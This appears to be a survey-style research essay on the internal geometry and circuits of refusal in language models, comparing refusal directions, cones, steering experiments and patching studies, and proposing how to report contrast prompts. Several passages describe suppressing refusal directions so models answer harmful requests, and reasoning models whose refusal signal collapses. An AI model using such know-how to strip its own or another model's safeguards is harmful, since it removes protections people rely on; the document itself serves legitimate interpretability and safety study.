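The simplest answer is that refusal has one direction, since a single vector has worked in nearly every chat model tried. Arditi and colleagues used one vector per model to change refusal in 13 models. *COSMIC* chooses its vector without looking at the text of the replies, and it did about as well as the earlier method in eight models of up to 72 billion parameters. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) defend a narrower version of this view in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, one direction worked for harmful requests, while the direction for over-refusals varied with the task, such as translation or sentiment analysis.

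Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has a whole cone of directions. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions $b_i$ with weights that are zero or positive, apart from the zero vector:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones with up to five orthogonal basis directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As a cone's dimension grew, its weakest vectors controlled refusal less well, especially in small models.

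Joad and colleagues argue that different types of refusal have different directions. They say that steering along any of these directions has much the same effect on how often a model refuses, but that the choice of direction affects the kind of refusal it writes.

### Eleven sets of refused prompts

Joad and colleagues took eleven sets of prompts from four public collections. Six sets concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that a model should decline because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The last set comes from XSTest.

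For each set, they computed the difference in means between 32 refused prompts and 32 benign ones. Ten of the sets share a pool of benign prompts from the WildGuardMix collection, and XSTest has its own. The table gives some of the resulting cosines for Gemma 2 9B.

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and crime assistance | 0.92 |
| No determinate answer and unsupported abilities | 0.80 |
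| Core safety and crime assistance | 0.73 |
| Core safety and unsupported abilities | 0.30 |
| Core safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Chance explains little of this spread. When the researchers drew new samples of 32 prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which selected neurons instead of directions, also found that hate and crime grouped together.

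The lowest cosine is the hardest to interpret, because both the refused and the benign prompts differ between the two sets. The name "over-refusal" may also be misleading. The main text describes the set as benign prompts that models wrongly refuse, but according to an appendix, the refused side consists of XSTest's unsafe prompts. If the appendix is right, the direction reflects the difference between unsafe prompts and safe ones that use similar alarming words.

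The source of the benign pool may have affected the other cosines. The benign pool and the core safety prompts both come from WildGuardMix, so any writing style peculiar to that collection cancels out for core safety. It doesn't cancel for the nine sets from CoCoNot and SorryBench, which could make their directions look more like one another and less like core safety. The cosines fit this explanation. CoCoNot's safety requests have a cosine of 0.88 with SorryBench's hate speech but only 0.66 with core safety. They also have cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the four non-safety sets, which come from CoCoNot too, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 for core safety. The collection can't explain everything, though, because CoCoNot's safety requests still group with the other safety sets.

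### Could the differences be topic?

The refused sets differ in subject matter, phrasing and the reason for refusal, and any of these could make their directions differ. Son and colleagues used matched controls, which remove much of the effect of topic and phrasing, and found a cosine of 0.71 between knowledge-based and safety-based refusals in the same Gemma model. But that figure comes from the layer where similarity was highest, while Joad and colleagues used a fixed layer.

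Joad and colleagues checked for topic in two ways. First, they had a language model label the subject of every refused prompt without telling it which of the eleven sets the prompt came from. The labels fell into 18 domains, and the largest, violence and weapons, covered 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all eleven sets, and technology and health each appeared in ten.

This rules out the simplest worry, that each set is about a single subject. Topic could still have had an effect, because a difference in means depends on the proportion of each topic in the two sets. If violence makes up 30% of one set and 2% of the other, the averages will differ even though both sets include it.

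For the second check, the researchers had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts in a set to keep their topic but invite refusal for a different reason. They computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts and the same benign pool, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests, and classified the reason Gemma gave for each refusal.

| Rewriting | Reason counted | Unsteered model | Steered with new direction |
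|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to capability | Model's limits | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Safety to underspecified | Unclear request | 14 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Safety to unsupported format | Model's limits | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Underspecified to safety | Harm | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Capability to safety | Harm | 26 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Unsupported format to safety | Harm | 26 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Only the first change is large. But for the last three rows, the original directions are a better comparison than the unsteered model, because they would have pushed Gemma away from safety reasons. In a separate test with 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limits when the researchers steered it with either the direction for unsupported abilities or the one for requests that treat it as a person. If those directions would have the same effect here, rewriting raised the number of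 safety reasons from about 0 to about 30 of 50, which is good evidence that topic alone doesn't determine a direction.

The link between direction and reason is weaker in other models. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety reasons.

### What a fixed benign pool leaves untested

Researchers who compare ten sets of refused prompts with one pool of harmless prompts can learn how the directions depend on the refused prompts, but little about how they depend on the harmless ones. A different harmless pool could change even the number of directions they find.

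Suppose two kinds of refused prompt have average activations of $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$. A common measure of how many directions a group of vectors occupies is the *stable rank*:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\text{total squared length of the vectors}}{\text{squared length along their main direction}}$$

It equals 1 if all the vectors lie on one line and 2 if they spread evenly over two directions.

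| Harmless average | Differences | Cosine | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 1) and (4, −1) | 0.88 | 34/32 ≈ 1.06 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 4/2 = 2 |

Both rows use the same refused prompts. These prompts have two directions at right angles when measured from a nearby average, but they seem to share one direction when measured from a distant harmless average, because their shared distance from the harmless prompts makes up most of each difference.

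Joad and colleagues came closest to testing this in an appendix, where they compared refused harmful prompts with harmful prompts that the model answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.47 with the usual one, an angle of about 62°, so changing only the contrast set changed the direction substantially. However, the new contrast set consisted of harmful prompts, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a different *harmless* set, such as versions of the refused prompts edited to be harmless.

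The appendix also gives two estimates of refusal's effect from the four-cell design, one among harmful prompts and one among benign ones. If refusal's effect simply added to harm's, the two directions would match, but their cosine was only 0.28. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since even the less stable direction had an average cosine of 0.77 between samples. Either refusal involves a different shift for harmful and benign requests, or the unusual prompts that a model misjudges differ from the rest in some other way.

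### Why different directions can act alike

Joad and colleagues compared the effects of their directions by steering each model on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that Gemma refused, then the percentage of benign ones.

| Direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
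| Core safety | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Unsupported abilities | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

At strength 100, the model refuses almost everything, so any differences between the directions would barely show. At strength 60, the direction for hate speech makes Gemma refuse every benign prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests makes it refuse fewer than half. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strength and converge at high strength, which is where the near-identical results come from.

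Their claim holds up better if we compare directions at the same rate of over-refusal. The direction for hate speech reaches 65% at strength 30, when Gemma refuses 98% of harmful prompts. The direction for unsupported abilities reaches 69% at strength 60, when it refuses 95%. The trade-off is similar, but it takes different strengths to get there. (The lower figures are puzzling. By design, the unsteered model refuses half the benign prompts, so a rate of 38% would mean that pushing Gemma towards refusal made it refuse fewer of them.)

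A shared component would explain this pattern. Take the directions $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0.4, 0, 0.92)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.32, and suppose the model refuses once the first coordinate has risen by 8. Adding the first direction then causes refusal at a strength of 10, and adding the second causes it at a strength of 20. The other coordinates could affect the wording of the refusal.

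Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for shared parts. For each set, they listed the 1,000 features whose firing rate on refused prompts most exceeded their rate on answered ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. This overlap may be weaker evidence for a common core than it seems, because only a small fraction of an autoencoder's features usually fire on any given token. If fewer than 1,000 features fired more often on refused prompts, features with a difference of zero would fill the rest of each list, possibly the same ones every time.

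Similar effects can't show that two directions represent the same thing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a small steering vector $v$ changes the model's output scores by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each score is to each coordinate. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and a large model may have many such $v_0$. They tested five traits, such as politeness and sentiment, but not refusal. Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 led to similar sentiment scores, but that result is informative only if each vector noticeably changed sentiment compared with no steering.

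### The refusals that remain

Suppressing a direction tests whether refusal depends on it. When Joad and colleagues suppressed a safety direction in Gemma, the model still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety sets, but at most 15% in each of the other sets. They conclude that refusals of non-safety requests also involve other components.

The split was less clear in Llama, which still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests and only 11% of the incomplete ones. The researchers chose all these prompts based on Gemma's behaviour, so some may never have drawn typical refusals from Llama.

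Some of the remaining replies may not be refusals in the usual sense. If a user asks about "this" without saying what "this" is, the model has to request clarification, even if it has little tendency to refuse. The classifier that Joad and colleagues used counted some of these requests as refusals, including a reply that asked what kind of food a friend likes before recommending a restaurant. Human annotators disagreed about such cases.

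The researchers also computed directions from a mixture of all eleven sets, to see whether one direction could account for every type. They repeated this with five random seeds, which changed only the refused prompts in the mixture. In Qwen 7B, suppressing the mixed direction eliminated 17% to 64% of refusals, averaging 35%. The averages for Gemma and Llama were 46% and 38%.

The main text gives much higher figures for a mixed direction: 87% for Qwen, 81% for Gemma and 70% for Llama. These match appendix results for other selections of prompts, and the Gemma and Llama figures are the best of five seeds. The evidence for a component shared by all refusals is therefore weaker than the main text suggests, and a result from one sample of prompts could be far from typical.

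### Searching for an effect

Wollschläger and colleagues start with a random vector and adjust it step by step until it has the effects they want, rather than subtracting one average from another. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it should make the model answer harmful ones while leaving its replies to harmless requests unchanged.

Optimisation doesn't push a vector to include the topic of the harmful prompts unless that helps produce the desired replies, whereas a difference in means can include the topic regardless. Consistent with this, suppressing the optimised vectors lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by less than suppressing the difference in means did in all seven models. But the researchers had trained the vectors to limit side effects, so some improvement was to be expected.

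The method still contains a contrast in its training prompts and target replies. Wollschläger and colleagues used 1,184 harmful prompts from the SALAD-Bench collection and as many everyday ones from Alpaca. For each prompt, they steered the model with the ordinary difference in means to produce a target reply that reversed its usual behaviour. The optimisation therefore trained the vectors to reproduce behaviour that the standard direction had already caused. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may limit how distinct the directions can be.

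Does a cone rule out a single underlying direction? The steering results alone don't. Suppose refusal depends only on an activation's component along one direction $c$, which lies midway between five basis directions at right angles:

$$c = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 + b_5}{\sqrt{5}}$$

Each basis direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $c$, so adding any vector in the cone increases the component along $c$. A five-dimensional cone of vectors that cause refusal can therefore exist even if only one direction matters.

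Suppression is a stricter test. If an activation lies along $c$, removing its component along one basis direction leaves $1 - 1/5 = 80\%$ of its length along $c$, which may still be enough for the model to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues also required their vectors to pass this test, and that part of their result is harder to explain with a single direction.

### What independence adds

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. When they suppressed either one, the activations in later layers also aligned less with the other.

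They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Directions $u$ and $v$ meet it if suppressing one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } v},\, u\big) \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

The same must hold with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. During training, the researchers penalised departures from this condition over the first 90% of layers, so their directions meet it only approximately. They found several such directions that affected refusal much more than random vectors did, though the effect shrank with each additional direction. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing several together had a larger effect than suppressing one.

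Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, show why this condition is useful. They computed a harm direction for each of eleven categories, using harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones, and removed the part along a general harm direction. Steering with the remainder usually increased the activations' alignment with general harm in later layers, even though the remainder was orthogonal to general harm where they added it. For some categories, it also led the models to classify harmless requests as harmful or to refuse them.

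Refusal directions that are representationally independent may still share part of a mechanism. They could feed into one late step that produces the refusal, which would fit the similar effects that Joad and colleagues found.

### Which disagreements remain?

Much of the dispute disappears once each claim includes its contrast case.

| Short claim | Claim with its contrast case |
|---|---|
| Refusal has one direction | The difference between harmful and everyday prompts gives one direction that is enough to change whether a model refuses |
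| Each type of refusal has its own direction | Different sets of refused prompts, compared with the same benign pool, give different directions |
| Refusal has a cone of directions | For a given set of harmful and everyday prompts and target replies, many vectors can each switch the model between refusing and answering |

All three can be true at once, because one direction can be enough to change refusal without being the only one that can, and two directions derived from different sets of refused requests can share the component that affects refusal.

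The choice of contrast case doesn't settle whether all safety refusals pass through one direction. Arditi et al. and Wollschläger et al. both compared harmful prompts with Alpaca, so the harmless set can't explain their different conclusions. The independent directions that Wollschläger et al. found are evidence against a single route. Their search used target replies produced with the standard direction, so a good next test would be to repeat it with target replies from another source.

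Researchers also disagree about how closely over-refusal resembles the refusal of harmful requests. Joad et al. and Maskey et al. both subtracted answered benign prompts from refused harmful prompts to get one direction, and from refused benign prompts to get another. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.10 in Joad et al. and 0.41 in Maskey et al. The studies used different models, layers and prompts, any of which could account for the gap. Maskey et al. also found that over-refusals spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests. But their over-refusals came from several tasks, while their harmful requests were direct instructions and requests to rephrase harmful text, so the extra dimensions may partly reflect the variety of tasks.

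Even with a fixed contrast case, the number of directions may vary with a model's training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse the same 40 chemistry questions, varying only how many different opening words the refusals used. The activations for refused prompts, measured from the benign average, had a higher stable rank when the openings were more varied. If larger models behave the same way, two models could need different numbers of directions just because one learned to begin nearly every refusal with "I'm sorry".

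## Which components carry refusal, and does the paired prompt decide the answer?

Adding a vector to a model's activations can change whether it refuses, but that doesn't show which attention heads or MLPs normally write the vector. Patching studies look for those components. Each study has to pair its refused prompts with counterfactual prompts, which range across studies from one-word edits to unrelated requests.

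Chu and colleagues describe a three-stage circuit in six chat models. "Harmful detection heads" attend to the dangerous word, "safety neurons" (single units inside the MLPs) pass the signal on, and "refusal heads" write it out during the reply. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) credit the last step to MLPs instead. In their account, attention makes harm readable early in the network, and late MLPs turn that signal into a refusal. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) reports one "gate" head in each of three models, followed by "amplifier" heads in later layers. Nguyen and colleagues find that the important components vary with how a model learned to refuse.

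| Study | Refused prompts | Counterfactual prompts | Output measure | Components named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 51 harmful requests | The same sentence with a harmless word swapped in | Refusal heads' contribution along a refusal direction | Detection heads, safety neurons, refusal heads |
| Weng and colleagues | 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench | JailbreakBench's harmless requests with similar sentence structure | Eight refusing words against eight complying words | Early attention, late MLPs |
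| Frank, Qwen3 8B | 120 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China | Parallel questions about other countries | Likelihood of the model's reply to the counterfactual | Head 17 in layer 17, amplifiers in layers 22 and 23 |
| Frank, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B | 120 harmful requests | Harmless requests with parallel structure | As above | One gate head in layer 13 of each model, later amplifiers |
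| Nguyen and colleagues | 256 harmful requests | Harmless requests from the collection that Arditi and colleagues used | Likeliest refusing word minus likeliest complying word | One attention head, late MLPs or many components equally, depending on training |

The Qwen row is only partly about refusal, because the model refused only a minority of the 120 questions. By an automated count, it refused 9, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. Two human raters counted 22 and 44 refusals.

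The studies conflict less than their labels suggest. Chu and colleagues do not compare the total contribution of attention heads with that of MLPs. In their models, switching off safety neurons weakened the refusal heads more than switching off detection heads did. In Frank's Qwen model, MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal on 120 varied questions, but about 61% on prompts about a single topic. Whether attention or MLPs appear to carry refusal therefore depends on the prompts.

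Which components carry refusal also depends on training. Nguyen and colleagues used the same 256 pairs on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the largest effect came from an attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). After fine-tuning with written reasoning, it came from an MLP that promoted refusal (+0.90). The counterfactual prompts can't explain that difference, because they were the same each time. Chance may explain some of the finer detail, though. In Gemma 2 9B, the ranking of components was stable across resamples for the version trained with reasoning (correlation 0.93), but much less so for the other two versions (0.45 and 0.39).

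### What the three main experiments did

To find detection heads, Chu and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends from the last token of the prompt to the word that differs between the two prompts. A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to "bomb" and 0.05 to "model" in the same position scores 0.25, the difference. To find refusal heads, they averaged the residual stream over each generated reply, subtracted the harmless prompt's average from the harmful prompt's, and measured how far each head writes along the resulting direction. That direction will include refusal, but also anything else that distinguishes a short apology from a page of craft instructions.

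They then swapped only the detection heads' outputs between paired prompts. The refusal heads' contribution changed as expected in all six models, though in Llama 3 it barely changed when the swap was made in one of the two directions. This is good evidence that the refusal heads respond to the detection heads' outputs, and not only to an earlier signal that both sets of heads read.

Weng and colleagues patched one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, at the position just before the reply. Copying these outputs from a harmful prompt into its harmless twin generally raised the score for refusing words, and copying the other way lowered it. To test whether the effect of attention passes through later MLPs, they copied attention outputs from the harmful prompt into the run on its twin, then repeated this while holding selected later MLPs at their original outputs.

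| Model | Harmless twins refused, out of 100 | With attention patched | With attention patched and MLPs held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |

Holding the MLPs fixed undid most of the change. On separate pairs, it undid 27% to 83% of the shift in the refusal score, while holding attention fixed at the same layers undid at most 19%. The evidence that particular MLPs carry refusal is weaker. In Gemma, holding the selected MLPs fixed blocked 82% or 87% of the effect, depending on the direction of the patch, but holding a random set of later MLPs fixed blocked 74% or 84%. In Qwen3.5 9B, holding even the selected MLPs fixed blocked less than a fifth of the effect.

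Frank used a less familiar output measure, based on a short reply the model writes to the counterfactual prompt. Frank measured how much less likely that reply is after the sensitive prompt, and how much of this gap closes when one head's activation is replaced with its activation from the other prompt. For the Qwen gate, copying in the counterfactual activation closed 1.13% of the gap. Frank ran this test on only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, chosen by earlier screens.

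This measure probably picks up topic as well as refusal. One pair contrasts a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with the same question about the Berlin Wall. Even a model that answers both freely is unlikely to answer the Tiananmen question with a reply about the Berlin Wall, so a head that carried only the subject of the question could close part of the gap. Frank reports that the gate attends to the politically relevant word, which a topic head would do too.

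Switching the gate off gives more direct evidence about refusal. With it off, five of the six later heads tested in Qwen contributed less towards refusing words, as did three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. But Phi still refused almost every time. Human raters counted 32 refusals in 33 replies with the gate off, compared with 33 in 33 from the unmodified model. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced the count to 8, so control over refusal seems to be spread across many heads.

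### When the two directions disagree

Chu and colleagues disrupted refusal in the harmful run and restored it in the harmless run, and they report how much of the gap between the two runs each intervention closed.

| Model | Disrupting | Restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
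| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

Restoring has the larger effect in every model. To see what this means, let $f(a, b)$ be the refusal heads' contribution, where $a$ is 1 if the detection heads have their harmful-prompt activations and $b$ is 1 if everything else comes from the harmful prompt. Scale it so that $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(1,1) = 1$. Then

$$\text{restoring} = f(1,0), \qquad \text{disrupting} = 1 - f(0,1)$$

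and therefore

$$\text{restoring} - \text{disrupting} = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - 1$$

In Llama 2, the detection heads on their own produce 65.5% of the gap. Disrupting them removes 30.3% of it, so everything else on its own produces 69.7%. These two shares add up to about 135%, so they overlap by about 35 percentage points, which is the difference between the effects of restoring and disrupting the heads (65.5 − 30.3).

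The overlap could mean that other components also detect the dangerous word and compensate when the detection heads fail. It could equally mean that the refusal heads' response levels off as their input grows. Suppose the refusal heads receive a signal of 10 on the harmful prompt, with 4 coming from the detection heads, and no other component duplicates the detection heads' work. Suppose signals of 4, 6 and 10 produce responses of 6, 8 and 10. Restoring the detection heads then raises the response from 0 to 6, or 60% of the gap, while disrupting them lowers it from 10 to 8, or 20%. Levelling off alone can therefore produce an asymmetry as large as the one in the real models.

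Both numbers measure the refusal heads' activity, not the model's reply, and both are relative to one kind of counterfactual. The asymmetry therefore doesn't show that detection heads are generally "more sufficient than necessary" for refusal.

Frank's results show the opposite asymmetry in Gemma and Qwen, where disrupting the gate has a larger effect than restoring it. The gate in Gemma accounts for 8.45% of the gap when disrupted and 1.34% when restored. In Qwen the figures are 1.13% and 0.34%, and in Phi they are almost equal, at 3.37% and 3.31%. These results don't contradict those of Chu and colleagues, who patched groups of heads and used a different output measure. They suggest that the gates in Gemma and Qwen have more effect alongside the rest of the sensitive prompt than without it.

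Frank treats a head that scores in both directions as a possible trigger, and one that scores mainly when disrupted as a possible amplifier. A different counterfactual could change a head's label. In the earlier toy model that refuses only explicit harmful requests, the harm signal would look like an amplifier if the harmless counterfactual were vague and like a trigger if it were explicit.

In Gemma 4 12B, Weng and colleagues' attention patch produced 44 extra refusals of harmless requests, but the reverse patch produced only 18 extra answers to harmful ones. These counts depend on how close the model already was to switching between refusing and answering each prompt. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones, and the unpatched model already refused 14 of them. The same patch might cause far fewer refusals of yoga questions, even if the same components carried refusal.

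### Which words count as refusing?

These studies also contrast possible outputs. When a researcher scores "I" against "Sure", "Sure" is the foil. Using a different pair of words can change how the components rank.

Suppose three components change the scores of four possible opening words as follows.

| Component | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| B | +2 | +3 | −1 | 0 |
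| C | +1 | +1 | −4 | +1 |

Subtracting the complying word's score from the refusing word's gives each component's effect.

| Component | "I" against "Sure" | "Sorry" against "Sure" | "I" against "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Component C ranks first in two columns and last in the third. It mostly makes the model less likely to say "Sure", but that doesn't make it refuse, because it can also comply with a reply that begins "Here are the steps". Components A and B also swap ranks when "Sorry" replaces "I".

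Real measurements show the same effect. Frank ranked Qwen's heads by how much they favour refusing words over the first word of the matched answer, then ranked them again with "The" in place of that answer word throughout. The rankings of all 1,152 heads stayed very similar (correlation above 0.98), but only two of the top five heads stayed in the top five. Researchers usually name the heads at the top of such a list, and those can change even when the overall correlation is high.

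Weng and colleagues add up the scores $z$ of several words on each side:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \sum_{r} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{c} e^{z_c}$$

Here $r$ runs over refusing words such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and $c$ over complying words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The highest score dominates each sum, which limits the benefit of using more words. If "I" scores 4 points above each of the other seven refusing words, it makes up 89% of the refusing sum. "I" can also begin a helpful answer, as in "I recommend".

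They repeated their comparison of attention and MLPs with four word lists in three models, and MLPs contributed more to refusal in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Qwen3 8B with a list of words typical of its own refusals and answers, which gave 7.7 for attention and 7.2 for MLPs. With the same model and prompts, their original list gave −1.9 and 16.7. Their broad conclusion holds up well, but in this model the choice of words determined which kind of component contributed more.

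Any list of opening words will miss some refusals. A model might decline with "That isn't something I can help with", or begin with "Here is some general safety information" and leave out everything the user asked for. A first-word measure would count the second reply as compliance.

Reasoning models make the problem worse. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled replies to harmful requests from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. A first-word measure would class nearly all of these replies as compliant.

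Yang and colleagues used a gradient-based approximation to patching to find *safety heads*, attention heads that contribute to safe behaviour, in ordinary chat models from the same families as the reasoning models. They built refusal vectors from these heads' outputs. On harmful requests, the reasoning models' activations dropped along these vectors at the first generated token, while the chat models' stayed high. The researchers call this a collapse of refusal. But the vectors come from models that tend to refuse immediately, so a model about to write "Okay" could score low even if it later refuses.

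The opening word of the reasoning seems to affect what follows. Making the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model start with a single safety-related word reduced its rate of harmful replies on one test from 37% to 4%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 49% to 20%. These results don't show that the low score along the refusal vectors caused the harmful replies.

Measuring at a different point in the output avoids part of the problem. Weng and colleagues took measurements from reasoning models just before the first word of the visible answer. In six Qwen models, the MLPs' contribution to refusing words was weak at the points they sampled during the reasoning and rose sharply when the answer began. A researcher who measured only the start of the reasoning could conclude that those MLPs play no part in refusal.

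### What changes when "bomb" becomes "model"?

When Chu and colleagues replace "bomb" with "model", they remove the harm and keep the grammar, but they also change the subject from weapons to crafts and swap an alarming word for a neutral one. The request also becomes less clear, because "a model" could mean a model aeroplane, a model of the solar system or a statistical model. The language model may need to reply with a clarifying question or settle on one meaning, and the components that do this could show up in the comparison. Chu and colleagues also use the two replies to define their refusal direction, so differences in subject and format can affect which refusal heads they find.

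The edit determines which word the method treats as harmful. "How do I make a bomb?" becomes harmless if "cake" replaces "bomb", but also if "survive" replaces "make". With the first edit, the method looks for heads that attend more to "bomb" than to "cake". With the second, "bomb" appears in both prompts, so the method looks for heads that attend more to "make" than to "survive". The harm comes from the combination of verb and object, but the score measures only attention to the word that changes. What counts as a detection head therefore depends partly on the counterfactual. An unrelated prompt about yoga wouldn't work at all, because almost every position would differ.

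The method also needs prompts with the same number of tokens. Subtracting attention position by position makes sense only if each position holds the corresponding word in both prompts. If a tokenizer splits "sandcastle" into two tokens but keeps "bomb" whole, every later word shifts by one position. Tokenizers differ, so a pair may line up in one model and not in another. Frank swaps a head's activations at every position that both prompts have, which would also mismatch words if "Tiananmen" took more tokens than "Berlin". Weng and colleagues avoid the problem by patching only the position just before the reply.

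This limit also affects which requests researchers can study. A request with one dangerous noun is easy to edit without changing its length. If the harm comes from a stated intention, or from several details that are harmless on their own but dangerous together, removing it usually takes more extensive rewriting. Circuits found using equal-length pairs may therefore explain only how models refuse requests that contain an obviously dangerous word.

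### Has anyone changed only the counterfactual?

None of the four studies in the first table repeated its circuit search on the same refused prompts with a different kind of counterfactual. Several checks come close to this test, but each is incomplete.

Chu and colleagues repeated their search on random 80% samples of their 51 pairs. The resulting sets of refusal heads overlapped by 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model. But two samples of that size share about 33 of their 41 pairs, and every pair uses the same kind of edit. The overlap shows that a few odd pairs didn't determine the result, but it is little evidence that other kinds of counterfactuals would identify the same heads.

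They also measured the heads they had already found on several kinds of harmless prompt. In Qwen3, the refusal heads scored 0.976 on harmful prompts, which is 0.620 higher than on harmless prompts written to sound harmful, 0.717 higher than on neutral prompts, and 1.030 higher than on maths problems. The heads respond more to harmful prompts in every case, but the size of the difference varies a lot with the contrast case. A new search using these prompts might have selected other heads.

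Frank found the same Qwen gate with sets of 24, 32 and 120 pairs. In Llama 3.2 3B, the leading candidate moved from layer 13 with 16 pairs to layer 27 with 120. The sensitive prompts changed along with the counterfactuals, so neither result isolates the effect of the counterfactual.

Frank selected attention heads in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. Comparing sensitive prompts with matched controls picked out a head in layer 77, while comparing them with encoded versions of the same prompts picked out one in layer 26. This is the most suggestive result, because the contrast case changed from a different question to the same question, encoded. However, the two comparisons also measured different outputs, which could explain why they picked out different heads.

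A direct test would keep the model, refused prompts and output measure fixed and change only the paired prompts. It would find one circuit using unrelated everyday requests and another using one-word edits of the refused prompts, then compare the two.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The circuits overlap as much as circuits from fresh samples of the same kind of pair | The choice between these counterfactuals hardly matters, though both could share a confound |
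| The circuit from one-word edits lies inside the other | The shared part responds to the edited word and the extra part to topic, request form or other wording |
| The circuits overlap little, but each works when tested with the other's counterfactuals | The model has several components that can do the same job |
| The circuits overlap little, and each fails when tested with the other's counterfactuals | The two comparisons isolate different steps, so neither circuit is "the" refusal circuit |

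The second result seems the most likely, since an unrelated request changes nearly everything that a one-word edit changes and much more besides.

Harmful requests that the model answers would make a more revealing third counterfactual. If Chu and colleagues are right that detecting harm and refusing are separate stages, and the model detects the harm in both prompts, the comparison should still identify the refusal heads but mostly not the detection heads. If it also identifies the detection heads, the model may be answering those requests because it failed to detect the harm.

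## How should a contrast be reported and stress-tested?

Papers on refusal usually report which prompts they compared but seldom repeat the analysis with different ones. A reader needs both the original prompts and the repeated analysis to judge a claim such as "this component carries refusal".

### Writing the contrast down

A complete claim has the form "why P rather than Q, compared with X", where P is what the model did, Q is the foil (what it could have done instead), and X is the comparison prompt. For example, a researcher might report that an attention head helps explain why a model refuses the bomb question rather than complying, compared with the same question about a cake. Jacovi and colleagues already recommend naming the foil, but naming X in the same sentence is only a proposal.

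Zhong and Li report enough detail for a reader to rebuild their direction. They name their two sets of 450 prompts, the system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant."), and the token position, and they give each layer as a fraction of the model's depth. To interpret the direction, a reader also needs to know how the two sets differ apart from harm.

The table shows a fuller record for an invented study.

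| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Why the model refuses rather than complies, compared with harmless edits of the same requests |
| Prompts | All 200 refused requests and all 200 edits, with the chat template and system prompt |
| Same on both sides | Sentence structure, number of tokens |
| Different between sides | Harm, refusal, subject matter, one word |
| Discarded | 85 pairs in which the model answered the harmful request or refused the edit |
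| Position | Last token before the reply, layer 14 |
| Reference value | Average over 100 other harmless edits |
| Output measure | Score for "Sorry" minus score for "Sure" |
| Repeats | Five random seeds, 100 resamples of the pairs |

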